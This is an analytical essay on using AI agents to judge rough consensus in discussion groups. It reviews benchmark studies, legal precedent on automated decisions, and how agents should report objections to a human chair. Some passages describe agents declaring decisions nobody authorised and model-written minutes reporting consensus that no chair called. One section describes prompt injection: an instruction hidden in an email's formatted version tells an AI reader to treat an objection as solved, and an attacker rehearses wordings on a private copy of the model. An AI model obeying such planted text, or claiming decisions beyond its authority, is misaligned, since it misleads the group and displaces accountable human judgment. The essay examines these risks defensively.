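Wikipedia provides a better test of how well models read discussions, because it has thousands of real ones that end in a recorded human decision. When somebody nominates an article for deletion, editors argue about it for a week. An administrator then reads the debate and in effect judges whether they reached consensus, closing it as "delete", "keep", "no consensus" or one of several other outcomes.

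Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *WiDe-analysis*, trained several small language models to predict these outcomes and tested them on 3,709 debates. Their best model was right 79 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, was 0.90 out of 1 for "delete" but only 0.34 for "no consensus". It identified only 31 per cent of the 239 debates that administrators had closed as "no consensus", and 37 per cent of its "no consensus" predictions were correct.

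Overall accuracy hides this failure because debates without consensus are rare. A program that never answered "no consensus" could still have been right in 94 per cent of the test debates, and one that always answered "delete" would have been right in 54 per cent. GPT-4o, given a few examples but no special training, was right in 77 per cent, close to the best of the specially trained models. However, its average F1 across the eight outcomes was only 0.45.

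The same researchers later built a larger collection of debates. In Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025), *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, the best model's predictions for debates without consensus were split almost evenly between "no consensus", "delete" and "keep". Wikipedia keeps an article when there is no consensus, so of the two mistakes, only a wrong "delete" would change the outcome, by removing the article.

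Editors usually begin a comment with a bold "keep" or "delete". In the 2024 experiments, hiding those words made the best model less accurate overall but better at identifying debates without consensus, of which it now found 44 per cent. The model also became much worse at recognising "keep", so it may simply have become less confident and moved some of its predictions to other outcomes. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the visible votes had been misleading the model, which is what Resnick would expect.

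Current models may do better than these figures suggest, because the trained models are small and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The benchmark also treats the administrator's decision as correct, so a model would lose a point for disagreeing even if the administrator had been careless. The experiments do not measure how often two administrators would close the same debate differently.

### How far people agree on the labels

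Some evidence shows how well people agree on the smaller question of what a single message means. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), two people independently sorted each message into one of five types, such as asking for information or agreeing with a choice. The messages came from three-person groups that were choosing a job candidate. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between coders after allowing for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.66 for messages that expressed consensus and between 0.71 and 0.79 for the other four types.

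That agreement is respectable, but it was the lowest of the five, and the chats were short exchanges between strangers with only three candidates to discuss. A mailing list debate over a protocol would probably be harder to label. If two careful readers disagree about whether "I can live with that" is support, an agent's score will depend partly on which reader supplied the labels.

### Objections that a reader can miss

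An agent can also omit an objection that is plainly in the record. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which 18 models summarised 3,000 opinions that Americans had written on ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the results. A chair who relied on such a summary of the backup discussion might read about the eight supporters but not about B.

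The researchers scored those summaries with a small model they had trained on 3,600 sets of human ratings. On another 900 held-out sets, its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though general-purpose models did worse, never exceeding 0.4. Each rating came from one person, so ordinary disagreement between raters may explain part of the mismatch between the models' scores and people's. The opinions were separate survey answers, so the test could not measure whether a model detects that a reply has dealt with an objection.

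Other disagreements don't appear in the conversation at all, so rereading it would not reveal them. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, the modern version, but the lead meant an older library written for the language Lua.

Liu and colleagues therefore have a model write multiple-choice questions about what the participants think they agreed to. Each participant answers alone, and different answers reveal a possible disagreement. For example, everyone in the backup group might accept "encrypt every backup by default" while the proposer means only new backups and D assumes that the program will also encrypt the old ones. The two would then give different answers to a question about what happens to existing backups after the upgrade.

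In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, a small model trained for this task found an average of 2.89 unvoiced disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed. That figure excludes disagreements the model missed, and some of those it found may not have mattered to the decision.

To measure how many disagreements language models miss, Liu and colleagues generated 300 artificial conversations containing known, hidden disagreements. When they asked nine models to list the disagreements directly, the best F1 was 33.8 per cent. Every model did better by writing questions for the participants. GPT-5.4, the best of them, found 58 per cent of the hidden disagreements this way, compared with 36 per cent when asked directly, and reached an F1 of 49.5 per cent. The participants in this test were simulated, and GPT-5.4 had itself generated the conversations, so the exact figures may not carry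 over to real teams. A human chair with only the transcript would face the same difficulty. The improvement came from asking participants questions, which an agent can do whether or not it has authority to declare consensus.

Quick agreement can also be a warning sign. In an experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups chose between candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt quiet members, or argue for an alternative when people agreed quickly without objections. With this help, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed unanimously on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. This does not show how accurately GPT-5 recognised premature agreement, because the experiment tested the three kinds of help together and even a badly timed challenge might have been useful.

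The helped groups also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement, after allowing for how much they talked. An agent that facilitates a discussion and then checks it for consensus is therefore partly measuring the effects of its own messages.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement from private answers, which avoided having to interpret messages. Before and after a five-minute discussion in groups of three, each of the 879 participants privately stated how they would divide money between charities. Facilitation by a model did not significantly increase agreement between these answers. Participants still preferred the facilitated discussions and felt more included in them, although measures of participation did not improve. An agent that inferred consensus from a friendly mood at the end of a discussion could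 therefore be badly wrong.

### How often a declaration would be wrong

None of these studies compares a current model's judgments with a chair's consensus calls on a mailing list. None reports how often an agent recognises a settled discussion, or how often it mistakes an unsettled one for settled. To know how far to trust an agent's declaration of consensus, a team would need both rates and the share of its discussions that are already settled when the agent reads them.

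Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of settled discussions, wrongly flags 10 per cent of unsettled ones, and declares consensus whenever it flags a discussion. The table shows the results for 1,000 discussions in two teams.

| | 60% settled | 20% settled |
|---|---|---|
| Settled discussions | 600 | 200 |
| Correct declarations (95% of settled) | 570 | 190 |
| Unsettled discussions | 400 | 800 |
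| Wrong declarations (10% of unsettled) | 40 | 80 |
| All declarations | 610 | 270 |
| Share of declarations that are wrong | 7% | 30% |

The detector performs equally well in both teams, but nearly a third of its declarations in the second team are false because that team has more unsettled discussions that it can mistake for consensus, and fewer settled ones.

The 20 per cent case is plausible. A chair usually considers calling consensus when a discussion seems to be winding down, by which time it may well be settled. An agent that monitors a channel could check after every message, and most of those checks would fall in the middle of an argument. Repeated checks would also give the agent more chances to declare consensus falsely. With a 10 per cent error rate, seven independent checks on one unsettled discussion would produce at least one false declaration 52 per cent of the time. Checks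 on the same thread are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still above 10 per cent. Having the agent check only when the chair asks would remove much of this risk.

To bring the share of wrong declarations in the second team down to 5 per cent, the detector could make only 10 false declarations alongside its 190 correct ones, which means wrongly flagging no more than 1.25 per cent of the 800 unsettled discussions. Catching more than 95 per cent of the settled discussions would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all of them would still make 80 false declarations out of 280, or 29 per cent.

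The team should therefore accept that the agent will miss some settled discussions if that means fewer false declarations. A missed discussion stays open until somebody closes it, which causes a short delay. Heller and colleagues similarly note that their models' tendency to detect negative sentiment where there was none would prolong a debate, whereas the opposite error would end it too early.

### Testing an agent before use

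Before testing an agent, a team should write down its definition of consensus, including how to treat silence and whether the group includes people who never took part. Otherwise, by Shao's figures, a third of the cases could switch between consensus and no consensus after the test.

The best test material is the team's own past discussions. The team should remove the chair's closing message from each one, since an agent that has read "we have consensus" needs no skill to detect it. An archive of finished decisions contains too few unsettled discussions, so the team should include threads that trailed off without a decision and cut some of the others off before anyone answered the main objection.

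Two people who know the work should then read each thread separately, list the open objections and decide whether there was consensus. Comparing their lists shows how much agreement we can reasonably expect from an agent. Some differences will disappear when one reader points out a message the other missed. If they interpret the same messages the same way but still disagree about whether there was consensus, the case is a matter of judgment, and it makes little sense to mark the agent right or wrong.

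The team should score missed objections separately from overall accuracy. Suppose an agent reads the original backup discussion and correctly describes the positions of the eight supporters and of A, C and D, but leaves out B. It has described eleven of twelve people correctly, or 92 per cent, but missed the unanswered objection about lost keys. The score should be the number of open objections the agent failed to mention, divided by the number the human readers found. An agent that labels every message an objection would never miss one, so the team should also keep a separate count of objections the agent invented or wrongly listed as open.

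Real threads may not contain enough difficult objections, but the team can add some. It could take a properly settled discussion and insert one unanswered problem, keeping the original for comparison. One version could state the problem bluntly, and another could raise it as a polite question like the one about the monthly billing job. The team could also move the message from the end of the thread to the middle to test whether the agent overlooks an objection when other messages follow it. A good agent should list the problem for every altered version and for none of the originals.

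Asking people is the only way to check for disagreements they never wrote down. During a trial period, members could privately answer two or three questions about what they think the group has decided, before they see the agent's reading. In the same period, the agent should log when it would have declared consensus but post nothing. The team could use the log to build its own version of the table above, including the share of discussions that are settled when the agent checks.

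People should do the marking, or at least read every case where the agent found consensus but the human readers did not. A second model can help sort the results, but model ratings correlate only weakly with human ratings, which is a good reason not to let that model decide who was right.

The team should keep the test threads and rerun them whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Rescorla found that changing the prompt might fix one troublesome session but make others worse, with no easy way to tell whether it had.

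A small test can rule an agent out much more easily than it can approve one. If the agent misses three of the first ten planted objections, the team can reject it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it wrongly finds consensus in no more than 1.25 per cent of unsettled discussions would take about 240 such discussions without an error. These would have to be separate discussions, not extracts from the same thread, and few teams have that many. Thirty discussions without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent, which is about the rate of the detector that was wrong in 30 per cent of its declarations.

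## Whether a chair's discretion can be delegated to an AI system

Suppose an agent passes all of these tests. It reads the backup group's thread, lists each open objection and invents none. It also notices that B has seen the plan for a printed recovery key and still thinks that people who lose one key will lose the other. Someone must still decide whether B's objection should delay the release, and two competent chairs could decide differently. The agent's accuracy in reading the thread does not give it the authority to make that decision.

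Whether an AI agent can be given the authority to declare consensus depends partly on who tries to give it. A chair might hand over the ruling to save time, the whole group might agree to be bound by an agent's ruling, or a software company might turn the feature on in an update. Most arguments for delegation are only about whether an agent would do the job well.

### The case for delegation

Human chairs have personal interests and allies. The chair of the backup group may have written the encryption code and may share an office with the proposer, and a ruling against B would save them both a month of work. Nottingham and Resnick would have such a chair stand aside for a co-chair or, if there is none, for an Area Director, an official who oversees IETF working groups. A team of twelve may have nobody equivalent, and everyone on it may want the release out, but the agent has no code in the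 release and no friends on the team.

Somebody writes the agent's instructions, though, and a chair who does so can tell it to favour progress or rerun it until it gives the convenient answer. A group can also guard against a biased chair without handing over the ruling. *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham's talk at the IETF's July 2026 meeting, presents software that lets a language model search the IETF's records. One suggested use is to have the model review a working group's last interim meeting and describe any bias by the chairs. Any member could run that check, and the chair would still make the decision.

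An agent can also read every message and apply the same standard to each. Under the Nottingham and Resnick draft, callers are to ignore a participant's reputation, affiliation and history with the group, and evaluate only what the person said. A chair who has argued with a participant for ten years will find that hard. A team could remove the names from a thread before the agent reads it, which is more reliable than asking a chair to disregard them.

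But the agent's complete reading is a reason to have it write a complete report, and a single standard has drawbacks. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, reports that parliamentary committees look for the risk that an automated system will apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that call for judgment on the merits of each case. An agent instructed to put security ahead of convenience would do so both for a hospital's laptops and for holiday photos on a disk in a safe. Looser instructions would let it distinguish the two cases, but then nothing would ensure that it treated similar objections alike.

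Many groups have no willing chair. *An Agentic Framework to Achieve Systematic Facilitation in Group Consensus Building*, by Gu, Li and colleagues, describes AI agents that assist human facilitators, or substitute for them where none are available. A manager agent follows an online discussion, breaks the group's difficulties into subtasks and assigns these to specialised agents. One encourages quiet participants to speak, another works on conflicts, and another determines whether the group has moved from generating ideas to converging on one.

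The proposal covers facilitation and gives no agent the power to declare consensus, and Gu and colleagues had not yet built or tested it. Still, an agent that determines that a group is converging differs little from one that announces that it has converged. Gu and colleagues also promise to preserve human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with a group that has no human facilitator. Whoever did the overseeing could probably also make the occasional contested ruling. Undisputed matters can pass if nobody objects within a set period, as they do at Apache. A group whose real alternative is deadlock, or rule by its loudest member, might still reasonably prefer an agent for decisions the group can undo.

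The best argument for delegation is that a group may choose its own procedure. Groups settle questions by voting, by arbitration and even by tossing a coin, which requires no understanding of the question. If all twelve members agree to accept the agent's ruling on B's objection, none of them seems to have grounds to complain.

This is largely right about the power to close a question, but delegating that power does not make the agent's statement true. "We have rough consensus" implies that the group addressed B's objection. If it did not, the group should record the result as a decision the agent made under a rule everyone accepted. Similarly, the Rust language team does not present a reversible decision made by one champion as the team's consensus.

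The possibility of appeal is a further argument for delegation, and it is strongest for an agent that calls consensus about as often as a chair would, on decisions that can wait for an appeal. Resnick accepts that human chairs will sometimes be wrong and relies on appeals, so it seems unfair to demand more of an agent with the same error rate. However, appeals correct only the errors that somebody notices and has the energy to contest, and people may act on the call first, as the engineer did with the old interface. An agent can also make calls with little effort, so the same error rate can produce many more wrong calls for the same few volunteers to review.

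### Objections that better models would weaken

To judge B's objection, the caller should have some idea how often people lose keys, how often thieves take disks and what else the program could do. Current models make errors in reading discussions, which is a reason for caution now but not a reason to think software could never weigh these risks as well as an ordinary chair.

More knowledge would not settle every trade-off, though. The record can show that the group compared a lost key with a stolen disk, but not which is worse. For such cases, Nottingham and Resnick advise groups to give priority to end users and to prefer an option that is useful to everyone over one that is ideal for some and severely harms others. But the person who loses the key and the person who loses the disk are both end users, and each option severely harms one of them, so even a better model with more information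 about both risks would still have to choose between them.

Participants can also plant instructions in the messages an agent reads. Because a language model receives both the thread and its own instructions as text, it may follow a sentence in the thread as though the group had given the order. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), an individual draft, points out that a mischievous participant could put such a sentence only in the formatted version of an email. The list's archive might display just the plain version, so anybody checking later would not see the instruction. In the backup group, a member's visible message might be "fine by me" while the hidden part tells any AI system to treat the problem of lost keys as solved.

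Farrell and Feng are concerned with participants who use AI tools to follow a list, and presume those people will need defences anyway. An attacker gains more when the software reading the message can close the discussion. A team can block the hidden version of the attack by giving the agent only plain text, and better models will probably resist more visible attempts.

The attacker would keep one advantage, the chance to rehearse, because anyone who can use the same model can try out wordings in private. If each wording independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the private copy behaves like the group's agent, a person who tries 300 wordings has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to post only that one. People who lobby a human chair have no copy of the chair to practise on.

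A further problem is that a model used by many groups will repeat its errors in all of them. Suppose a hundred groups each receive a polite technical question that a careless reader could mistake for a minor comment. If each group has a human chair with a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, and the chairs err independently, about five groups will go wrong. The chance of more than ten going wrong is about 1 per cent.

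Now suppose that all the groups use the same agent, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has this blind spot. The average is still five mistakes, but there is now a 95 per cent chance of none and a 5 per cent chance of a hundred. Real groups phrase their questions differently, so their errors would not match this closely. OPC identifies the same danger in government, listing a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation.

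A shared fault is also easier to repair, since one correction reaches every group. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, which is unlikely if groups never compare their calls. Better models would have fewer blind spots, though the remaining errors would still appear in many groups at once.

### Objections that would remain

Even a model with perfect reading comprehension, unsurpassed knowledge of backups and immunity to manipulation could not prove that its ruling against B was correct, because the opposite ruling was also defensible. A caller can justify a call by being right only when the question has one right answer. A discretionary call stands because someone the group trusted with the choice made it and will take responsibility for it.

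A model can easily give reasons for a ruling, but standing behind one also means being accountable for it afterward. If users start losing their backups next month, B can go back to the chair, who has to explain the ruling to a colleague and may lose the position over it. A group can also replace its agent, but the agent has no standing among the members to lose.

Nottingham has written norms for AI tools that reflect the same concern. Someone who uses a tool to draft an IETF contribution must send it themselves, and must be able to understand and defend the text as well as approve it. Another norm, for tools that interpret discussions, is that agreement among vocal participants is a signal and nothing is decided until a chair declares it. Nottingham presents these norms as personal opinions at an early stage and wrote them for participants, but they apply at least as well to a chair, whose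 words have more effect.

Feng, the co-author in Farrell and Feng who uses AI to write to mailing lists, considers it unacceptable to delegate the thinking itself, which includes asking an AI system what to conclude and signing the output. A chair who asks an agent whether B's objection is outweighed, and posts the answer, has delegated the thinking in this way even if the answer is good.

A defender of delegation might reply that a person can agree in advance to answer for whatever the agent rules. Australian legislation typically does this. According to OPC, a law that authorises automated decisions has to name, by position or title, the person who is ultimately responsible, and it usually treats the system's decision as that person's own. B then has someone to complain to, but that person may never have considered B's objection.

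People who lose an argument may also accept the result partly because someone accountable for it has listened to them. This is a psychological claim, so it may be false for some groups and may change as people get used to agents. Evidence from related settings is mixed. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' study liked having a model as facilitator, but the model never ruled against anyone.

Farrell and Feng's draft began when a reader on an IETF mailing list identified another participant's message as AI-generated and stopped engaging. According to Farrell, such a reader cannot be confident that they are really discussing the topic with the person who sent the message. An agent that openly acted as chair would not create that particular doubt.

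*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of automated administration in that country, reports massive public criticism of two purely digital procedures, one for emergency aid during the Covid pandemic and one for a property tax reform. The critics may have objected more to the policies or the forms than to the absence of a person.

None of this shows whether B would accept an agent's ruling, but teams could test it. They could take some old disputes, write one ruling, with reasons, for each, and ask half the readers to imagine that a chair wrote it and half that an agent did. The readers would then say whether they would accept the ruling, appeal or leave the group. The most useful answers would come from readers who agreed with the losing side, since winners have little reason to complain about procedure. Twelve people are too few for this test, so several teams would have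 to pool their results. Even a high rate of acceptance would not settle whether a chair's discretion can be delegated to an agent, because people can trust a fluent agent that is wrong.

### Sub-delegation and section 35a

A chair's authority comes from somebody else, such as the group, an employer or a parent organisation. In public law, the rule against sub-delegation says that someone with delegated power may not pass it on without permission from whoever granted it. The rule is a presumption, so legislation can permit sub-delegation. It protects the original choice of person. A group that chose its chair for patience and technical sense has not also chosen the software the chair uses.

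Nottingham and Resnick follow a similar principle when a chair has a conflict of interest. The decision goes to someone who already holds authority in the IETF, and the chair cannot appoint a friend to make it. Under either principle, a chair can still ask a human or AI assistant to collect the messages about lost keys, as long as the chair makes the ruling.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely automatically if a legal provision allows this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the case meets them, and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent.

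By analogy, section 35a would let software run a ten-day objection window that the backup group had adopted, but not rule that B has found a real problem and that the alternatives are worse. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars also consider full automation unsuitable for decisions that balance interests and for decisions in which third parties must take part. A contested consensus call fits both descriptions.

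The boundary is less clear than the wording of section 35a suggests. When the law gives an authority discretion but the facts leave only one lawful choice, full automation may be permissible. For example, if the backup group's parent organisation forbids unencrypted backups, B cannot win and the chair has nothing to weigh. Other decisions formally allow one answer but depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which a program may be unable to apply. "Substantial support" is a similar phrase. Some scholars would read section 35a as excluding those decisions too, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no basis for that reading in the law's history.

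German practice has not tested these hard cases much. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give only a few examples of fully automated decisions, including notices for the broadcasting fee and motor vehicle registration. The authorities' decision-making programs are mostly deterministic, so people can trace each step and predict the result. Parliament wrote its 2016 rule for software like that and might write a different one for a language model.

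Other German laws are already looser. The tax code allows automatic assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and taxpayers can request an official in a section of the tax return. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 does not ban automating discretion, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means. A later bill in the state parliament proposed to permit fully automatic procedures and the use of AI in general, subject to other rules. Section 35a is therefore good evidence that a legislature can exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but not that it must.

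### The Pintarich case

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that read like a decision although no official had made one. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and an accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template system, which in December 2014 produced a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January. The letter described this amount as including interest.

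The officer sent the letter without reading it. Pintarich showed it to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last permitted day. The tax office later said it had never decided the request about interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the charge.

All three judges on appeal thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest. They reasoned that such a decision needed both a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion, in part because he wrongly believed he lacked authority over so large a sum. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

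Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether other people would understand the letter as a decision. The officer had the authority, had the request in front of him and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown a decision on the ground that the text differed from what its officer had been thinking. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, and wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

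The engineer who switched off the old interface was in much the same position as the bank. On the majority's approach, the agent's post about Friday was not a decision, because nobody with authority had concluded that the team agreed. On Kerr's approach, if the team regularly let the agent close discussions, it could not disown this post by showing that the team lead had never considered the matter. But if the agent had no such role, Kerr's approach would not make its post a decision, just as people may safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, to use his example.

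Neither opinion decides whether software may exercise discretion, because the template system did not weigh any considerations and everybody accepted that the power belonged to an official. Kerr noted that some Australian statutes already let a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. OPC now advises that any automated system making decisions under legislation needs express authority, and that agencies should get further advice before automating a discretionary or evaluative decision.

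A general law on automated decision-making is still under discussion. The government has put its Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, introduced in September, would create a mandatory framework. The bill responds to Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful. It would also let people override automated decisions, but the government was unlikely to support the bill, according to an article on Chaney's website.

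### Delegation by the chair, the group or a vendor

Public law is a weaker guide for a voluntary group. A tax office has power over people who never agreed to its procedures, so it needs authority from a legislature. The backup group can rewrite its own rules, and a member who dislikes them can leave. Because the group grants the chair's power and is also subject to it, the rule against sub-delegation restrains only the chair, and the group can authorise a delegation that the chair could not make alone. Public law becomes somewhat more relevant when leaving is hard, as it is for employees, or when decisions affect outsiders, as decisions on technical standards do.

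Without the group's approval, a chair can ask an agent to search, sort and draft, but should not announce that the agent's rulings will take effect. Even if the charter allows the chair to appoint a deputy, for example, the group probably had a person in mind, so the chair should ask the group before appointing an agent.

In the IETF, a chair might not be able to delegate the determination of consensus to an agent even with the group's permission. Bradner's rules, as Nottingham and Resnick quote them, allow a working group to determine consensus by humming, a show of hands "or any other means on which the WG agrees". The same passage leaves the determination to the chair, so even if an agent counts as one of those means, the more natural reading is that it could supply evidence, as a hum does. Nottingham and Resnick's replacement text would remove the phrase. The bar on setting aside the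 IETF's wider decisions would probably also prevent a group from making an agent its chair.

An independent team has no such superior, but its members can give an agent real authority by consenting to it. They need to know which decisions the agent will make and how to challenge them. A person should declare consensus on the arrangement itself, because otherwise the agent would be certifying its own appointment. If a member objects to the arrangement, the others have to answer that objection as they would any other, and saying that they trust the agent doesn't answer it. People who join later haven't agreed to the arrangement, so the group should publish the rule and review it periodically.

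The group can also limit the authority it delegates. It might confine the agent to decisions the group can reverse within a week, and let any member ask for a human ruling instead, much as the German tax return lets a taxpayer ask for an official. Members who trust the agent will seldom use that right, so constant requests would show that the group's consent to the delegation was weaker than it seemed.

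A vendor's default setting does not give an AI system the authority to declare a decision. Suppose a team's chat service adds a feature that posts "Decision reached" whenever a thread goes quiet. No member proposed it, and the administrator who accepted the update had no power to appoint a chair. The members' silence about the setting is not consent, because nobody asked them. Readers will still act on the posts, and by Kerr's reasoning, a team that had relied on them for months would find it hard to disown one. The team should switch the feature off or state wherever the posts appear that they do not settle anything.

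A vendor can also undermine a properly made delegation by replacing the agent's model overnight, because the members agreed to be bound by the agent they had tested. The group's rule should therefore suspend the agent's authority whenever its model or instructions change, until the members have rerun their tests and agreed again.

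## How an agent should report evidence to a human chair

Few groups will want to go through all that to appoint an agent as caller, so most will keep a human chair and use the agent to help with the reading. The chair's needs depend on what the chair has to write afterwards. For a contested decision, Nottingham and Resnick want the declaration to state the decision precisely enough to act on, along with the objections the caller ruled on, the options the group weighed and, unless it is obvious, what would justify reopening the question. An agent that writes "broad support, some concerns" doesn't help the chair write this declaration, because the chair has to reread the thread to find out what the concerns were.

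People who missed the discussion will read the report too. In *Barely literate minutes*, a 2012 exchange on an IETF mailing list, one participant argued that a group relying on a meeting for its consensus owes those who weren't there minutes from which they can work out what happened and why. That is a reasonable standard for an agent's report as well.

### What goes into the report, in order

1. State the exact question and the version of the proposal. "Encryption" is only a topic. "Should the next release encrypt every backup by default?" is a question people can answer. If the text changed during the discussion, date each version, since a message of support means little until the chair knows which text its author had read.

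2. List each objection with its author, a link to the message and the author's reasons. The name is there so that the chair can go back to the person, and should not affect how much the objection counts. Nottingham and Resnick find an objection hard to weigh if nobody can tie it to a use case, so the agent should include who would suffer and how, if the objector explained that. It should not invent a use case for them. Two people who oppose the same thing for different reasons have made two objections.

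3. Under each objection, list the replies and whether the objector responded to them. Note what kind of evidence a reply contains. Nottingham and Resnick treat running code as stronger evidence than a promise to write some, and timing a nightly backup is likewise better than guessing how long it will take.

4. Mark every objection that has no reply, and put these first. The agent should not drop one because it looks trivial or seems to repeat an earlier point, since setting an objection aside is the caller's job.

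5. Separate stated support from silence. Name the people who wrote in favour and the people who wrote nothing, without guessing what the second group thinks.

6. Name the channels and people that the report does not cover. Evidence often sits in another system. When Hallam-Baker took notes at an IETF meeting in November 2025, he copied down the results of shows of hands because he did not know for certain that the software was keeping them.

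7. State uncertainty about particular messages. "C may have withdrawn the objection or given up" gives the chair something to ask about, whereas "confidence: medium" does not. Rescorla notes on Educated Guesswork that the same transcript does not always produce the same minutes, so it is worth running the agent three times and including any objection that turns up in any run. If it missed a given objection in one run out of ten, and the misses were independent, it would miss that objection in all three only once in a thousand. The misses won't be independent, because the same model is reading the same awkward sentence, but a false alarm costs the chair only a click on the link.

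8. Suggest questions for the chair to ask. Resnick describes a chair who asks whether everyone is OK with format A, gets objections, asks the same about format B, gets more, and concludes that the group is deadlocked. Resnick would ask, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then ask for reasons, because people who merely prefer something else are less likely to answer. He also warns that opening with "Who supports going forward with this proposal?" can itself produce more support. An agent that drafts questions should therefore avoid "Are we all happy to move on?"

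### Two reports on the backup group

The twelve people who maintain the backup program left their chair with an unanswered objection from B about lost keys, an ambiguous "do what you want" from C, and nothing from D. A poor report on their thread might read:

> The group showed strong support for encryption by default. Members raised concerns about older machines, lost keys and speed, and the proposer revised the text in response. No objections remain. The consensus score is 92%. The next step is to merge the change for Friday's release.

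A better one, with invented dates and message numbers, would be longer:

> The question is whether the next release should encrypt every backup by default, with a setting that turns encryption off. This is version 2 of the proposal, posted on 5 March (message 14). Version 1 had no such setting. I found no reply to B's objection of 4 March that anyone who loses the key will lose the backup (message 10). C objected on 4 March that encryption will make the nightly backup too slow (message 11). Two members doubted this (messages 12 and 13), but nobody in the exchange gave a measurement. On 11 March C wrote "do what you want" (message 16), which may mean that C withdrew the objection or gave up. A objected on 3 March that some users have machines too old for encryption (message 9), then accepted version 2 after the proposer added the setting (message 15). The proposer and seven others supported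 version 1 (messages 1 to 8), but those seven have not commented on version 2. I found no message from D. This report covers only the mailing list, which has no notes of the phone call about speed mentioned in message 13. The chair could ask everyone what happens to a user who loses the key and, once somebody has answered, ask B whether they can live with version 2, and if not, why not. The chair could also ask C whether they still want someone to time a nightly backup before the release, the seven earlier supporters whether they support version 2, and D whether they have seen the proposal.

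The short report does not identify the version, so a chair who reads "strong support" cannot tell that seven of the eight supporters have endorsed only a text that the proposer has since replaced. It also omits D and the phone call, so the chair would have no reason to look for either.

The shorter report's second sentence is its most misleading, although it is arguably accurate. Members raised three concerns, and the proposer revised the text in response to one of them. Putting these facts together suggests that the revision also dealt with lost keys and speed. The longer report links the revision only to A's objection.

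"No objections remain" is false, since nobody replied to B. It also contradicts the 92 per cent score that follows it, which counts C's resignation and D's silence as agreement and leaves B as the one person not agreeing. A chair would have to convert the percentage into a number of people to notice this.

The short report ends with an instruction to merge, which makes sense only if somebody has already called consensus. The longer report ends with questions, and B's objection comes first because it is what the chair most needs to deal with.

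Small choices of wording still matter in the better version. If the agent had written that "neither member gave a measurement" in reply to C, it would have been correct, but it would have made the replies look weaker than the objection, even though C had not measured anything either.

### Verdicts that look like observations

An agent can answer the chair's question without using the word "consensus". If it lists eight supporters and adds "no objections remain", the chair has almost nothing left to decide. Saying that no objections remain requires a judgment that the group has addressed each one. The chair can check the claim "Every objection in messages 1 to 16 has at least one reply", and would find it false in this thread. "Every objection has been answered" is a stronger claim, because a reply may miss the point.

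Readers may also not know what a score measures. It could be the share of people in favour, or the model's estimate of the probability that the group has consensus. The share leaves out who the others are and what they said, and the probability is still a verdict on whether there is consensus. Either way, the chair needs a threshold to use the number, and a chair who disagrees with a posted 92 per cent will have to explain why to people who have already seen it. A count is harmless enough if it specifies the version, as in "eight people supported version 1", and the agent lists those people's names.

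A program could easily catch some of this by holding a draft for human review whenever words such as "agreed", "resolved" or "no objections" appear outside a quotation. It would miss the sentence about the proposer's revision, so someone should still compare a sample of reports with the threads.

### Rescorla's prompt

Two people in the IETF have already written instructions for models on this point. Rescorla published the full prompt behind the automatic minutes. In it, Rescorla tells the model to act as an expert technical writer, turn the transcript into minutes, and remember that "consensus is not judged in IETF meetings; it is established separately". Rescorla then gives "a poll of the room was taken" and "a sense of those present indicates..." as examples of acceptable wording.

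Supplying replacement wording is sensible, because the model has to write something after the participants hum. The phrase about the poll is the safer of the two, since it records an event. "A sense of those present" is an interpretation, and among Quakers the "sense of the meeting" is the decision itself. It would be better for the model to report the question, the result of the poll and what the chair said next.

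But the prompt also asks for "any decisions made" and, where applicable, a section headed "Decisions and Action Items". Rescorla had good reason to include these, since the IETF's rules require minutes to cover decisions. But a model given that heading and a transcript of a friendly discussion may well list a decision that nobody made. This could partly explain why the minutes kept reporting consensus that no chair had declared. Rescorla and Nottingham spent some time rewording the prompt to stop this, but did not get the results they had hoped for.

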